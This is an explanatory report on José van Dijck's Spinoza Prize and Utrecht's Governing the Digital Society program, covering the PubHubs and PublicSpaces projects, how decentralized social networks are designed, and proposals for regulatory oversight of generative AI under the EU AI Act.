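# José van Dijck's Spinoza Prize and Utrecht University's "Governing the Digital Society" Program

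## How the program and the prize came about, 2019–2021

José van Dijck (born 1960) is a Dutch media scholar at Utrecht University. In 2019 she and three colleagues founded Governing the Digital Society (GDS), a research program on how digital technologies govern society and how society should govern them. In 2021 the Dutch Research Council (NWO) awarded her the Spinoza Prize, the highest scientific award in the Netherlands. It came with €2.5 million for research, most of which she planned to spend on GDS.

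According to her Utrecht University staff page, *Prof. dr. José van Dijck*, Van Dijck graduated from Utrecht in 1985 and took a doctorate in comparative literature at the University of California, San Diego, in 1992. In 2001 she became a full professor at the University of Amsterdam, where she chaired the media studies department and later served as dean of humanities. In Computer Weekly's *Dutch scientist receives top award for work on digital media’s effect*, she recalled that she began at Amsterdam by studying television in the digital age and turned to social media as Facebook and similar sites emerged. From 2015 to 2018 she led the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, the first woman to do so, and in 2017 she moved to Utrecht.

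In *The Platform Society* (2018), José van Dijck, Thomas Poell and Martijn de Waal ask how a society can safeguard its public values when so much of its life runs through online platforms such as Google, Amazon and Facebook. GDS later took up this problem. In Utrecht University's summary, a platform's interface, its reputation scores and the algorithms that match supply with demand help shape society. They affect how affordable public transport is, how varied journalism is and how schools organize teaching.

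Van Dijck traces the problem to how platforms make money. Most follow market principles that leave little or no room for public values, according to Utrecht University's *NWO Spinoza Prize awarded to media scholar José van Dijck*. Facebook, for example, offers its services in exchange for data about its users' behavior, an arrangement that is hard to reconcile with privacy or autonomy.

Public values are what a society wants its institutions and technologies to respect. Van Dijck's lists of them vary. In a joint interview with the computer scientist Bart Jacobs in I/O Magazine (2021), she named security, privacy, transparency, sovereignty, democratic control and good governance. GDS also lists accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Commercial platforms are often efficient, so the program's subject is wider than a contest between public values and business. Public values also conflict with one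 another.

GDS studies three processes that put these values under pressure:

- **Datafication** is the turning of social life into data. Van Dijck's example, in DUB's *Spinoza winner José van Dijck researches digital media*, was ClassDojo, an app with which teachers reward pupils with hearts or stars. One teacher gave it up after her pupils began competing for hearts. The app also passed school results and information about behavior to a data company.
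- **Algorithmization** is the handing of decisions to algorithms. Van Dijck pointed to SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting fraud, as a debacle from a time when people paid little attention to which data served which purpose.
- **Platformization** is the growing dependence of whole sectors on online platforms. Seventy percent of Dutch primary school pupils work with Google Chromebooks and Google Classroom, according to Utrecht University's *Platformisation of education*. During the pandemic, iPhone owners had to download CoronaCheck, the Dutch corona passport, from Apple's App Store, so the state relied on a private company's shop to distribute a public document.

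### The founding of GDS

GDS began as a "focus area", Utrecht's name for a funded research network that crosses faculties. The university announced in *€ 1.6 million for research in four new focus areas* that it would invest that sum from September 2019 through August 2023. The other three areas covered higher education, human-centered artificial intelligence, and migration. The university published only the total. An even split would have given each area €400,000 over four years, enough to coordinate a network but not to employ many researchers.

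The four founders came from different fields. Van Dijck brought media studies, Mirko Tobias Schäfer critical data studies (which examines the social effects of collecting and using data), Albert Meijer the study of public governance, and Anna Gerbrandy law. They were not starting from nothing. Data School's *Governing the Digital Society is a new focus area at Utrecht University* describes a PhD program that they already had under way, with six projects:

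- algorithmic governance in municipalities
- the tracing of ethnicity in data sets
- fundamental rights on social media platforms
- the role of alternative social media in democracies
- data monopolies and competition law
- the effect of platform architecture on social infrastructures

The Data School, a Utrecht group that works on data projects with outside organizations, had been testing policy options with public bodies since 2015. Several municipalities were already using the Data Ethics Decision Aid, a procedure the group had developed for assessing data projects. The new status therefore gave people who were already collaborating shared funding and a common name.

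From January 2020, the program organized much of its work in special interest groups, as planned in Utrecht University's *About*. Each group has at least three researchers from at least two faculties, according to Utrecht University's *Special Interest Groups*. By 2026 there were eight groups, on subjects including disinformation, streaming video, digital migration and the platformization of education. Utrecht University's *Organisation* names Van Dijck and the media scholar Anne Helmond as directors. Helmond and the legal scholar Nadya Purtova have joined the four founders on the core team.

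### What "governing" means

Utrecht University's *How to develop and apply principles of (good) governance in digital societies?* has the program's research question as its title. *Introduction* (van Dijck, van Es and colleagues, 2025), the opening chapter of the program's book *Governing the Digital Society*, distinguishes two meanings of "governance". In the first, digital technologies govern people. The design of a social media platform, for example, can help hate speech spread, or it can curb hate speech and encourage constructive debate. In the second, people govern technologies through laws, government strategies and the policies of a single school or city.

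Van Dijck and colleagues begin their case for studying both together with the internet activist John Perry Barlow's 1996 declaration that cyberspace was independent of governments. They find two false assumptions in it. One is that technology enters society from outside, when each shapes the other. The other is that only governments govern. Private companies now own much of the infrastructure of digital societies. Most governments depend on a few of those companies for the platforms, chips and servers they use in their daily work, so a government that wants to regulate these companies is also their customer.

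The program's central claim is that nobody can take public values "off the shelf" and install them in a technology. Values conflict; for example, more security may mean less privacy, and a more accurate system may be harder to control democratically. Societies also disagree about what good governance is, so a balance that suits one country or sector may not suit another. Van Dijck and colleagues conclude that the people concerned have to negotiate, and that much of this happens inside institutions such as schools, hospitals, city councils and news organizations.

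In the I/O Magazine interview, Van Dijck and Jacobs spoke over Microsoft Teams because Utrecht University had privacy concerns about Zoom, although both found Zoom the easiest program for video calls. The University of Amsterdam, also a public university and subject to the same privacy law, weighed convenience against privacy differently and allowed its staff to use Zoom.

The same case shows a weakness in the idea of negotiation. Utrecht could choose between two American products but had little say over how either worked. Van Dijck complained that public institutions have to use commercial systems whose features they cannot change and whose basic conditions they can hardly control. A school that bargains with Google is in a similar position. Stakeholders can negotiate what an institution wants, but this doesn't give the institution the power to get it. For that it needs either a law that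 binds the supplier or an alternative product, and Van Dijck's plans in 2021 involved both.

The program's emphasis on local negotiation is also in some tension with its stated aim of finding general rules for fair governance at every level, from the single institution to the European Union. If the right balance depends on the setting, general rules can probably offer more guidance on how to deliberate than on what to decide. Much of the program's later work does consist of procedures and lists of questions.

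### The 2021 prize

NWO announced van Dijck and three other Spinoza Prize laureates on September 3, 2021, according to Dutch Physics Council's *Spinoza Prize 2021* (2021). The others worked on catalysis, quantum nanoscience and the immunology of parasitic infections. *José van Dijck Awarded with Spinoza Prize*, published by PERITIA, a research project on trust in expertise to which she belonged, noted that she was the only laureate from the social sciences and humanities. The selection committee praised her "groundbreaking interdisciplinary research" and said her insights helped people understand the effects of new media and advanced the debate about public values. It also stressed her influence outside the university, where she regularly advised politicians on digital policy, including pandemic apps.

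Laureates may spend the money on research and on activities that put knowledge to use. Van Dijck told DUB, a Utrecht University news site, that she had a month to write her plan. She already knew she wanted to hire young researchers, especially postdocs, and to help PublicSpaces, a coalition of public organizations trying to depend less on big technology companies. Speaking to Computer Weekly, she mentioned support for Kennisnet and SURF, which provide digital services to Dutch schools and universities. She also hoped GDS would soon help design and test open-source tools, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse.

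By December, Van Dijck had told I/O Magazine that 80 percent of the prize, or €2 million, would go to GDS. That is five times what the program would have received from an even split of the university's original funding. Part of the prize would go to PubHubs, a new social network she and Jacobs were starting. Jacobs had just won the Stevin Prize, a sister award of the same size for researchers whose knowledge has had exceptional impact on society.

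Her spending plans may seem at odds with what she told DUB at the time, that building a European platform ecosystem was "unfeasible" because Europe was too far behind the United States. She described a world with two ecosystems, an American one under five large companies and a Chinese one controlled jointly by government and companies. She thought Europe was good at regulating, and cited the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which had led American companies to adapt their systems. She wanted Europe to go on to negotiate over transparency and data portability, so that someone leaving WhatsApp for Signal could take their data along. She also questioned why Apple and Google alone should own the app stores.

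An ecosystem, though, is much larger than a tool. A person can doubt that Europe will replace Google and still think that a school or library should have somewhere else to hold an online conversation. Van Dijck told I/O Magazine that she and Jacobs did not want to build a new Facebook, and that governments should reinvest in public infrastructure and their own technical staff.

The interview also described two working alternatives that the public sector had been unable or unwilling to adopt. SURF had hosted a video-calling service on the open-source platform Jitsi, but people started using commercial services when the pandemic came, and SURF dropped Jitsi in early 2021. Jacobs had developed IRMA, an app that lets people log in without revealing more about themselves than necessary. He said officials knew it well but felt obliged to treat it like any company's product, since favoring it could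 bring lawsuits for distorting the market.

### Which money paid for what

GDS had already run for two years on university funds before the Spinoza Prize, so the prize did not create it. This is easy to get wrong because the university itself called GDS a "Spinoza-funded research programme" in a 2024 job advertisement, reposted as ResearchTweet's *PhD Impact of Digital Technologies on Public Education (in The Netherlands)*. The university's original commitment ended in August 2023. One of the sister areas announced its renewal for 2024 to 2027 in Utrecht University's *Our focus area continues for four more years!*. GDS has also continued, but no public figure was found for its university funding after 2023.

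The prize supported Fabian Ferrari's postdoctoral work on the governance of AI from 2022 to 2024, according to the Centre for Digital Humanities' *New CDH affiliated member*. He may have held one of the two two-year posts in Van Dijck's Spinoza project that Helmond advertised in 2022 in *Postdoc positions 'Governing the Digital Society'*. Utrecht University advertised another two-year post in 2024 in *Postdoctoral researcher “Governing the Digital Society”*. A PhD position advertised later that year concerned big technology companies and AI in Dutch public education.

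The prize also helped produce two books. According to Van Dijck's author note in the 2025 volume *Governing the Digital Society*, the prize made the book possible. In *Collaborative Research in the Datafied Society* (2024), Schäfer, Van Es and Lauriault thank Van Dijck for using the grant to give Schäfer and Van Es time for research. The grant did not cover all of that book's costs, and Lauriault paid €3,750 toward the open-access fees from her own research funds.

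Van Dijck's funding of PubHubs is less clearly documented. *PubHubs* (2024), from iHub, the Radboud University research center where the network is being developed, states that Van Dijck and Jacobs both spend part of their prizes on it, but lists only Jacobs's Stevin Prize as a sponsor. Mathilde Sanders has worked on the network's governance as a GDS postdoc, but her biography in PublicSpaces' *Mathilde Sanders* does not name the post's funder. Neither Van Dijck nor NWO appears to have published a full account of the €2.5 million, so the 80 percent figure remains a statement of intent from 2021.

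Other research under the GDS name has had separate funding. Niels Kerssens, who leads the group on education, studied platforms in primary schools from 2021 to 2024 on a personal NWO grant, according to Digital Child's *Dr Niels Kerssens*.

The largest separate source of funding is AlgoSoc ("The Algorithmic Society"), a consortium of five Dutch universities led by the University of Amsterdam. It studies automated decision-making in the news media, the legal system and health care. In 2022 it won €21.3 million from Gravitation, a government program for ten-year projects that NWO administers. Utrecht University's *Millions in funding allocated to research into ‘the algorithmic society’* put Utrecht's expected share at about €3.5 million. That is more than the whole Spinoza Prize. Van Dijck and Meijer led the Utrecht team and Schäfer was a member, so three of the four founders of GDS were also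 working for AlgoSoc. Van Dijck was still contributing in October 2025, when AlgoSoc's *Public Values in the Algorithmic Society* listed an article by her and the consortium's two Amsterdam leaders on whether Europe can deliver on its AI rules.

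## Designing social networks around public values, 2021–2026

Two linked Dutch projects have tried to provide software for public institutions that want to depend less on American platforms. The PublicSpaces coalition examines the software its members use and looks for alternatives. It also helps with PubHubs, the social network that Van Dijck and Jacobs began in November 2021. Van Dijck and the postdoc Mathilde Sanders also wrote a general guide to designing such networks, which treats decentralization as at least six separate choices, each favoring some public values over others.

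### PublicSpaces

Dutch broadcasters, festivals and cultural institutions started PublicSpaces in 2018, according to *Creating PublicSpaces* (Bogaerts, van Dijck and Zuckerman, 2023). By January 2026 it had over 40 members (ESNS, *Pepijn Lemmens*). The broadcaster VPRO, a founding member, illustrates the members' problem: it uses Facebook and YouTube to promote its documentary series that criticizes big technology companies.

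The founders first wanted to build their own social media platform. They soon concluded that they could not, and settled on the broader aim of non-profit software that serves the common interest. Such software should be decentralized, self-governing and compatible with existing networks. They left out hardware and data centers, for which they lacked the expertise and money.

The coalition's main tool is the Digital Power Wash, which an organization uses to audit its own software. Staff list every digital tool they use and answer yes-or-no questions about each under five headings: openness, transparency, accountability, autonomy and user-centeredness, which includes privacy. Each heading counts for 20 points out of 100. The organization then plans replacements and publishes the scores and the plan.

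VPRO first tried this on nine of its 25 tools. Tracking pixels, which companies such as Meta supply to target advertisements, scored below 20. VPRO began looking for alternatives to them and decided to replace Google Analytics with Matomo, which also measures web traffic but complies with the coalition's values.

Equal weighting makes the score easy to compute, but it is also a value judgment. A tool that fails completely on user-centeredness can still score 80. Bogaerts and colleagues acknowledge that the audit depends on organizations being honest about themselves, and that it can identify gaps in the available software but not fill them. VPRO could replace Google Analytics but had no substitute for YouTube, because its audience was there.

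### How PubHubs works

PubHubs returns to the founders' original idea on a smaller scale. It consists of separate "hubs", each run by an organization such as a library, school or patients' association for its own public. The developer van Stekelenburg described it in *PubHubs, a community network based on public values* (2023) as centered on groups rather than individuals. Each hub has its own server running an adapted version of Matrix, an open standard for exchanging messages between servers.

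Its treatment of identity is the most unusual part. PubHubs uses Yivi, the app formerly called IRMA ("I Reveal My Attributes"). An attribute is a single fact about a person, such as being over 18 or living in Utrecht. The system works in four steps:

1. An organization that can vouch for the fact, such as a municipality, signs it digitally, and the user stores it in the app.
2. A hub asks for that one attribute.
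3. The user agrees to share it.
4. The app sends the attribute with proof that the signature is genuine.

The hub receives the information that the user lives in Utrecht, but not her name, street or date of birth. This protection depends on which attributes the hub requests, since some, such as an email address, can identify a person on their own.

PubHubs checks a user's attributes when she logs in to the network and, where necessary, again when she enters a room in a hub. PublicSpaces explains that it also gives her a different pseudonym in each hub. The pseudonym stays the same between visits, so other members can recognize her and moderators can hold her accountable. But a patients' association and a sports club cannot compare their records to find out that she belongs to both.

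The pseudonyms are codes that are hard to remember. Radboud University's *Security Of Identicons* gives "a3g-a48" as an example and says that few people would notice if another user's code changed. The developers considered adding a small computer-generated picture to each code. They worried that some users would find their picture offensive, and that an impostor could keep registering accounts until one got a picture similar to another user's.

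Van Dijck and Jacobs (2020) had already argued in *Electronic identity services as sociotechnical and political-economic constructs* that building an identity system takes more than engineering skill and legal compliance. In PubHubs, privacy conflicts with ease of use, since most people know how to use a password but far fewer have an app that holds signed attributes.

### Who built it, and how far it had come

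Radboud University develops the software. Utrecht has worked on governance and ways to safeguard public values, according to PublicSpaces, while VPRO and a regional library have studied possible uses. Van Dijck also presented the project publicly, but her group contributed mainly to the network's rules and purposes.

By late 2026 PubHubs had a test version and at least one pilot, but little sign of wide use. Civic Interaction Design, a research group at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, studies how organizations could use PubHubs. The group reports in *Why community platform PubHubs might be the ticket for your organisation* that the pilot partner was Ypsilon, an organization for relatives of people with psychosis. It found in *What if social media were not commercially driven but had public values* that municipalities liked the concept but wanted clearer examples of it in practice.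 PubHubs calls the project unfinished in an undated description of its code.

The journalist Peter Olsthoorn was harsher in the autumn of 2026. In Netkwesties' *Sociaal net van De Waag en wetsvoorstel Barbara Kathmann tegen big tech*, he called PubHubs a failure so far. He wrote that Van Dijck, by then emeritus, had not kept a promise to create competition for big technology companies, and that Jacobs had spent five years on technology that hardly anyone wanted. The first charge is debatable, since the two had said in 2021 that they did not want to build a new Facebook. The second is more serious because even in a modest network, a library's hub is of little use unless the library's public joins it.

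### Six choices

In a chapter of the program's 2025 book, Sanders and Van Dijck object to the usual contrast between "centralized" platforms such as Facebook and "decentralized" ones such as Mastodon. A network can be decentralized in one respect and centralized in another. They list three technical choices and three organizational ones:

1. **Software.** Open-source code favors transparency and shared innovation. Proprietary code can be easier to use and to earn money from. GebiedOnline, a small Dutch network for neighborhoods, chose proprietary software to stay financially viable.
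2. **Protocol.** A protocol is the set of rules by which servers exchange messages. Some protocols favor open access, and others make it easier to verify who users are, which can make a network safer.
3. **Data servers.** Spreading data over many servers makes it harder to profile users and means that one failure does not stop the whole network. With a single server, people can sign up and find each other more easily.
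4. **Content moderation.** Communities that set their own rules have more freedom of speech and more control. A central moderator can act against illegal and harmful content across the network.
5. **Ownership.** A cooperative gives its members a vote, but it may struggle to raise capital or to reach decisions when members disagree. A company with one dominant owner can act quickly and answers to few people.
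6. **Business model.** Advertising based on personal data pays for staff and security at the expense of privacy. Donations and volunteers protect users' independence but provide less money and less certainty.

The protocol can determine which kinds of moderation are possible later. Sanders and Van Dijck compare ActivityPub, which Mastodon uses, with Matrix. On Mastodon, a user opens an account on one server with a name and a password, and only that server checks her login. When she posts, her server sends the message to her followers' servers. The network as a whole never checks who she is, so a person banned from one server can sign up at another.

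An ordinary Matrix user also has an account on one server, but the Matrix specification covers the login procedure, while ActivityPub leaves it to each server. Nimmo Smith and others proposed replacing Matrix's procedure with OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard. With Matrix, developers can more easily put one common login in front of many servers, which Sanders and Van Dijck call a "single point of entry".

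Matrix allows a common login but does not include one. In PubHubs, a separate program called PubHubs Central provides it, and the developers have switched off the exchange of messages between hubs. A group of Mastodon servers could also agree to share a login service, though ActivityPub would not help them do it. PubHubs thus combines a centralized login with decentralized hubs, the kind of mixture that Sanders and Van Dijck recommend. Both worked on PubHubs, so their chapter is not an independent endorsement of its design.

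### Mastodon and Bluesky compared

Mastodon and Bluesky both offer short public posts and attracted people leaving Twitter (now X) after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, but they differ on most of the six choices.

| Choice | Mastodon | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Open source | Largely open source |
| Protocol | ActivityPub | AT Protocol |
| Data servers | Thousands of independent servers | At first one company's; independent operators have since joined |
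| Moderation | Whoever runs a server sets its rules | The company runs a moderation service, which other operators can also use |
| Ownership | Many server owners; a nonprofit maintains the software | Bluesky PBC, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose |
| Business model | Donations, sponsors and grants | Venture capital |

The chapter's comparison is partly out of date. Sanders and Van Dijck describe Bluesky as running on one server, based on a 2023 report. By March 2026 an independent operator had started on the same protocol, according to *Solidarity Social Launch* (2026). The operator promised users they could change providers and keep their contacts. Bluesky's server structure has therefore become more like Mastodon's, but Bluesky is still a company backed by investors.

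A protocol can allow people to spread out across servers, but it cannot make them do so. Mastodon has thousands of servers, yet Sanders and Van Dijck cite a 2019 measurement in which three cloud companies hosted about two-thirds of its users, with 30 percent on Amazon alone. Newcomers also tend to choose the same few servers. Matrix has a similar problem, and *Matrix Live S13E03* (2026) describes a working group that tries to steer new users away from the main server, matrix.org.

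Funding explains some of the difference in convenience. In 2023 about 8,500 donors gave Mastodon some €30,000 a month, or roughly €3.50 each. Its founder, Eugen Rochko, was then the only employee and had turned down venture capital on principle. Refusing investors protected Mastodon's independence but left little money to improve an interface that many newcomers found awkward. Rochko stepped down as chief executive in November 2025 and transferred his ownership of the trademark to the nonprofit.

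PubHubs aims to host conversations within a closed group, which neither network quite does. Bluesky's engineers made restricted-access data a "major focus" for spring 2026, according to Connected Places, but had not decided how it should work. Matrix already supported private group conversations, which makes it a sensible choice for a patients' association.

### Gab and moderation without a center

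In 2019 Gab, a right-wing network known for extremist content, began running its own Mastodon server, which Mastodon's open-source license allowed. No company owned the network, so none could expel Gab, and there was no central login to withdraw. Server administrators could block Gab to keep its posts from their members, but Gab stayed online and could still exchange messages with any server that had not blocked it.

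Sanders and Van Dijck conclude from the episode that even a decentralized network needs some central features, above all a common set of rules. They also point to the lack of a central login, which a network can use to exclude people after repeated misconduct.

A login would probably not have kept out Gab, which arrived as a whole server with its own members. Keeping out a server requires someone with the authority to decide which servers may join. PubHubs can do this because it is a closed network, but whoever admits hubs then holds some of the power that critics dislike Facebook's owners having.

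Matrix has since added another partly centralized element. Its moderation used to be mostly reactive, with a bot removing spam five or ten seconds after it appeared. *Matrix Live S11E23* (2026) reports a proposal that lets a room send each message through a "policy server" first, and other servers accept the message only after it passes. This supports the chapter's claim that decentralized networks end up needing shared controls, but it doesn't settle who writes the policy.

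### What the framework leaves open

The six choices help designers see what they are giving up, but not how much privacy to trade for convenience. Two groups could go through the list with equal care and build opposite networks, and Facebook could defend its answer to every item. Sanders and Van Dijck offer the list as an aid to deliberation and ask designers to explain their choices to users. Those explanations would be useful because they would make a platform easier to criticize, but they would not set a standard that a platform could fail.

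The choices also constrain one another. Decisions about software and protocol made it possible for Gab to join Mastodon, and those decisions had already limited what moderators could do. A designer who weighs each element separately could miss these constraints.

The list, presented as "at least" six elements, may also need additions. PubHubs' partners drew up a different list in Civic Interaction Design's *Design for Civic Social Media* (2025). It covers governance and moderation but makes authentication a separate choice, and it adds personalization and the balance between physical and digital contact. Authentication deserves its own place because it is the main difference between PubHubs and Mastodon.

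Sanders and Van Dijck concede that two problems remain unsolved. Networks need enough users to be worth joining, and many small networks can scatter people unless the designers agree on common standards. Governments have made some progress on standards for their own staff. In January 2026, a Swedish working group recommended an open protocol for chat between public bodies, citing services built on Matrix in France, Germany and Luxembourg, according to *Matrix Live S11E21 live from the Matrix Hackathon at FOSDEM 2026* (2026). But a library cannot make its visitors join a hub the way a ministry can choose a chat program for its employees.

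### Whether people stay

There is little evidence on how widely people use alternative social networks. Sanders and Van Dijck describe two waves of people leaving X, the first mainly to Mastodon in 2022 and the second to Bluesky after the 2024 American election. They report that Mastodon's interface disappointed many in the first group, but give no figures for how many stayed. Waag Futurelab's *Public Nodes* states that adoption and use of these alternatives "remain limited". Waag, an Amsterdam research center and founding member of PublicSpaces, promotes these networks, so it has no obvious reason to understate their success.

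Hyves, a Dutch social network that had 10 million users in 2010, came back in September 2026 after 13 years offline. Quell (2026) reported in *Dutch social media site Hyves makes a comeback* that its owner, the media company Mediahuis, hoped to benefit from nostalgia and distrust of American companies. New registrations soon fell sharply, according to Netkwesties' *Is de herintroductie van Hyves al mislukt na neerwaartse cijfers?*. Registrations don't show how many people stayed, but the case suggests that a familiar name and a central owner are not enough to make a social network succeed either.

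Waag is preparing its own public-interest social network, Oso.social, which it hopes to open in early 2027. It chose a German hosting company and Bluesky's AT Protocol, which will let users reach people already on Bluesky. Until Waag's own moderators are ready, Oso will use Bluesky's moderation service, so the Dutch project will depend on an American company to check for illegal content. The newspaper *Trouw* plans to test Oso with about 150 readers.

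## Three conditions for overseeing generative AI, 2022–2026

The Utrecht researchers were helping to plan PubHubs, so they could influence its design. They had no such influence over ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022 without disclosing most of what went into it. Fabian Ferrari, whose post the Spinoza Prize funded, worked with Van Dijck and the language technology researcher Antal van den Bosch on how democratic institutions could oversee such systems. The three conditions they proposed were that outsiders must be able to observe generative AI, inspect it and get it changed.

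Their first paper, *Foundation models and the privatization of public knowledge* (Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch, 2023), was a short comment in a scientific journal on foundation models, the large AI models that developers train on broad data and that many applications depend on. The three researchers worried that private companies would come to own a growing part of how people produce knowledge, while scientists could not replicate or test the models. They wanted models to be both open and public. In AlgoSoc's 2023 summary, "open" means that outsiders can examine and replicate a model in detail, and "public" means that everyone can use it as a utility. A free chatbot can be available to everyone but closed to inspection, while a school without the computers to run a downloadable model gains little from its openness.

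The three conditions followed in November 2023, when *Observe, inspect, modify* (Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch, 2023) called them industrial observability, public inspectability and technical modifiability. Ferrari developed them further in a chapter of the program's 2025 book, *The Governance of Generative AI* (Ferrari, 2025), where "industrial observability" became "analytical observability". Both 2023 papers credit NWO's Spinoza program, so the prize clearly supported this work.

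They also briefed the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy, which was preparing a "vision for generative AI" with other ministries. According to Utrecht University's *UU researchers advise government on regulation of ChatGPT and other generative AI*, they wanted the rules to specify which technical details companies must disclose and to whom, including independent researchers. They said regulation alone would not be enough while a handful of American and Chinese companies dominated the field, and recommended investing in open and public alternatives, such as the open multilingual model BLOOM. They expected such models to need continuing state support because Big Tech has far more computing power.

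### Deciding what to regulate

Ferrari starts from the "regulatory object", meaning whatever regulators understand themselves to be regulating. Identifying it can take work. For a German law on high-frequency trading, regulators had to separate the trading algorithm from the firm that owned it and the platform it traded on before they could decide which algorithms were manipulative. With genetically modified crops, authorities needed an official label and a standard test before they could trace the crops from farm to table.

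Ferrari uses Van Dijck's image of a "platformization tree", introduced in 2021, to locate the object of oversight in generative AI. Applications such as chatbots are at the top, foundation models form the trunk, and the computing infrastructure of chips, servers and data centers is beneath them. A change in the trunk can affect everything above and below it. A regulator who examines only ChatGPT therefore misses the model inside it, which other companies' products may also use.

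The EU's AI Act has since supplied the label "general-purpose AI model". As adopted in 2024, the Act also presumed that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. This test is crude, because a model below the threshold can be dangerous and one above it harmless, but an official can apply it without first working out everything the model can do.

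### Observe, inspect, modify

Ferrari prefers "observability" to the more common "transparency" because developers keep changing their models. A company can be transparent when it publishes a report, but the report may be out of date a month later. Observers need to be able to keep following the whole tree, including which companies supply computing power to which others.

Inspectability concerns who may look at what. Ferrari uses a scale by the researcher Irene Solaiman that runs from fully closed to fully open, with intermediate steps such as access through a company's servers or a downloadable model. He does not ask companies to open everything to everyone. Greater openness can reduce security. Stanford took its open model Alpaca offline over safety concerns, and Ferrari accepts that a closed model with strong safeguards may be better. He is more critical of "model cards", in which developers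 describe a model's data, biases and intended uses. Researchers and American senators have criticized cards from OpenAI and Meta for leaving out too much.

Modifiability is the ability to change a model so that it respects particular public values. A regulator might want less bias, better protection of personal data or a watermark that identifies AI-generated content. The purpose a watermark serves depends largely on who requires it. China forbids people to remove the labels from AI-generated content, and Ferrari regards its watermarking rule as a form of censorship. He thinks watermarks can serve democracy in the EU, provided that Google or OpenAI does not decide alone how they work.

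Ferrari considers the conditions useful only in combination, since a regulator who can see a fault but cannot get it fixed has achieved little. Even together, they describe access to the technology and leave out what people need to use that access. A patients' association with permission to inspect a medical chatbot's training data, for example, would still need someone able to read it. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* proposes three different conditions: affected groups need the capability to organize, a separation of powers, and independent information.

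### The five layers of a model

Ferrari, Van Dijck and Van den Bosch divide a foundation model into five layers. A model card can describe each layer, but closer inspection requires the files themselves.

| Layer | What an inspector examines | Who can change it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text, images or video | The developer, before training, to reduce bias and harmful output or comply with privacy law |
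| Fine-tuning data, for adapting a trained model to a task | Text, dialogues and labels | Whoever adapts the model, to control its behavior or comply with privacy law |
| Neural network architecture | A configuration file | The developer, or users who can train the model, to reduce its size, training time or energy use |
| Trained weights, the numbers a model acquires in training | A weights file | The developer, or users who train from scratch; Ferrari sees "no reason to modify" them |
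| Scripts for training and producing output | Computer code | The developer, or users who train from scratch, to replicate the model or control its output |

Two of Ferrari's examples, both old by the standards of 2026, illustrate the list because they are at opposite ends of the scale. GPT-3.5 was the closed model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and an international group of researchers trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer.

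| Layer | GPT-3.5 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | OpenAI named some sources, such as Wikipedia, and withheld others | The developers listed the datasets |
| Fine-tuning data | Undisclosed | Published for BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned version |
| Architecture | A transformer, the usual design for language models; details undisclosed | Published |
| Trained weights | Not released | Available to download |
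| Scripts | Code for sending requests to the model | Training code published |

Even the disclosed facts about GPT-3.5 can be confusing. Ferrari puts its training data at 45 terabytes, or about 300 billion words, but 300 billion English words take up only around two terabytes. The 45-terabyte figure probably describes raw web text before OpenAI filtered it. An inspector would need to know whether a figure describes the text before or after filtering, because the filtering determines what the model learns from.

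Closed companies sometimes disclose a single layer. Google, for example, named the databases it used to fine-tune its medical model Med-PaLM, including more than 200,000 sets of questions and answers. The list of layers shows this partial openness, which a general demand for "AI transparency" does not.

The layers mostly cover how developers make a model, though, and include little about what it can do. Nobody can find a prejudice or an ability to deceive by reading the 176 billion numbers that make up BLOOM's weights. An inspector has to run and test a model to learn how it behaves, and Ferrari's table has no separate row for behavioral testing.

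### Is there a reason to modify the weights?

Ferrari's claim that there is "no reason to modify" a model's weights is too strong. He explains that the weights are the end result of training, so changing them by hand would probably make the model worse. But fine-tuning normally changes the weights, and his own table gives good reasons to fine-tune. Researchers have also edited weights directly. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues changed individual facts in a GPT model this way.

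Regulators will often discover a fault after a company has released its model. Retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive. The company can put a filter around the model, but if the model itself has to change, further training is usually the practical option. A regulator who took the table literally would give up further training, the most useful kind of modification.

Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to inspect and improve, but also easier to misuse. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

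### What the AI Act requires in late 2026

When Ferrari finished his chapter in December 2023, France and Germany wanted to exclude foundation model providers from the AI Act, but the final law includes them. Their obligations began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

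The Act goes furthest toward observability. A company must tell the European Commission once it knows that a model it is building will count among the most advanced, and it must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. The Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice for doing so, and its AI Office spent the first year discussing compliance with them. Ferrari's lecture slides, *The Governance of Transformers* (2026), also list incident reports and continuing duties after release. These rules cover models, the trunk of the tree, but do much less to reveal who controls the chips and data centers below.

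Regulators gained more access to models than the public did. Developers must document a model's architecture, training process and data for the AI Office. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission can also demand further documents and access the model for its own evaluations. The public gets a summary of the training data. Ferrari, Van Dijck and Van den Bosch had asked for independent researchers to have a general right to inspect models. Researchers have no such right, although the Commission can appoint outside experts.

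The Commission can also order a company to correct a violation or reduce a risk, and can fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore get models modified, but the Act leaves the technical method largely to the developer. Ferrari quotes a 2023 draft from the European Parliament that would have obliged developers to train and design their models with safeguards against illegal content. The final Act has no such general rule. He also expected a requirement to use less energy, but his 2026 slides mention only disclosure.

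Whether the AI Office can use these powers well depends partly on its size. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organization Pour Demain judged the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also draw on outsiders' knowledge. It has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

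### Hummel's objection

Lisanne Hummel, a doctoral researcher in economic law at Utrecht, argued in the next chapter of the same book that the Act intervenes too late in an AI system's life. Hummel (2025) explains in *The Long-term Usefulness of Regulating AI in the EU* that the Act's strictest rules concern the use of AI in high-risk sectors. Schools, banks and governments therefore carry much of the burden, while a few large companies develop the models. A school can do little about bias that comes from a model's training data, and it cannot tell its pupils about changes that the developer has not disclosed.

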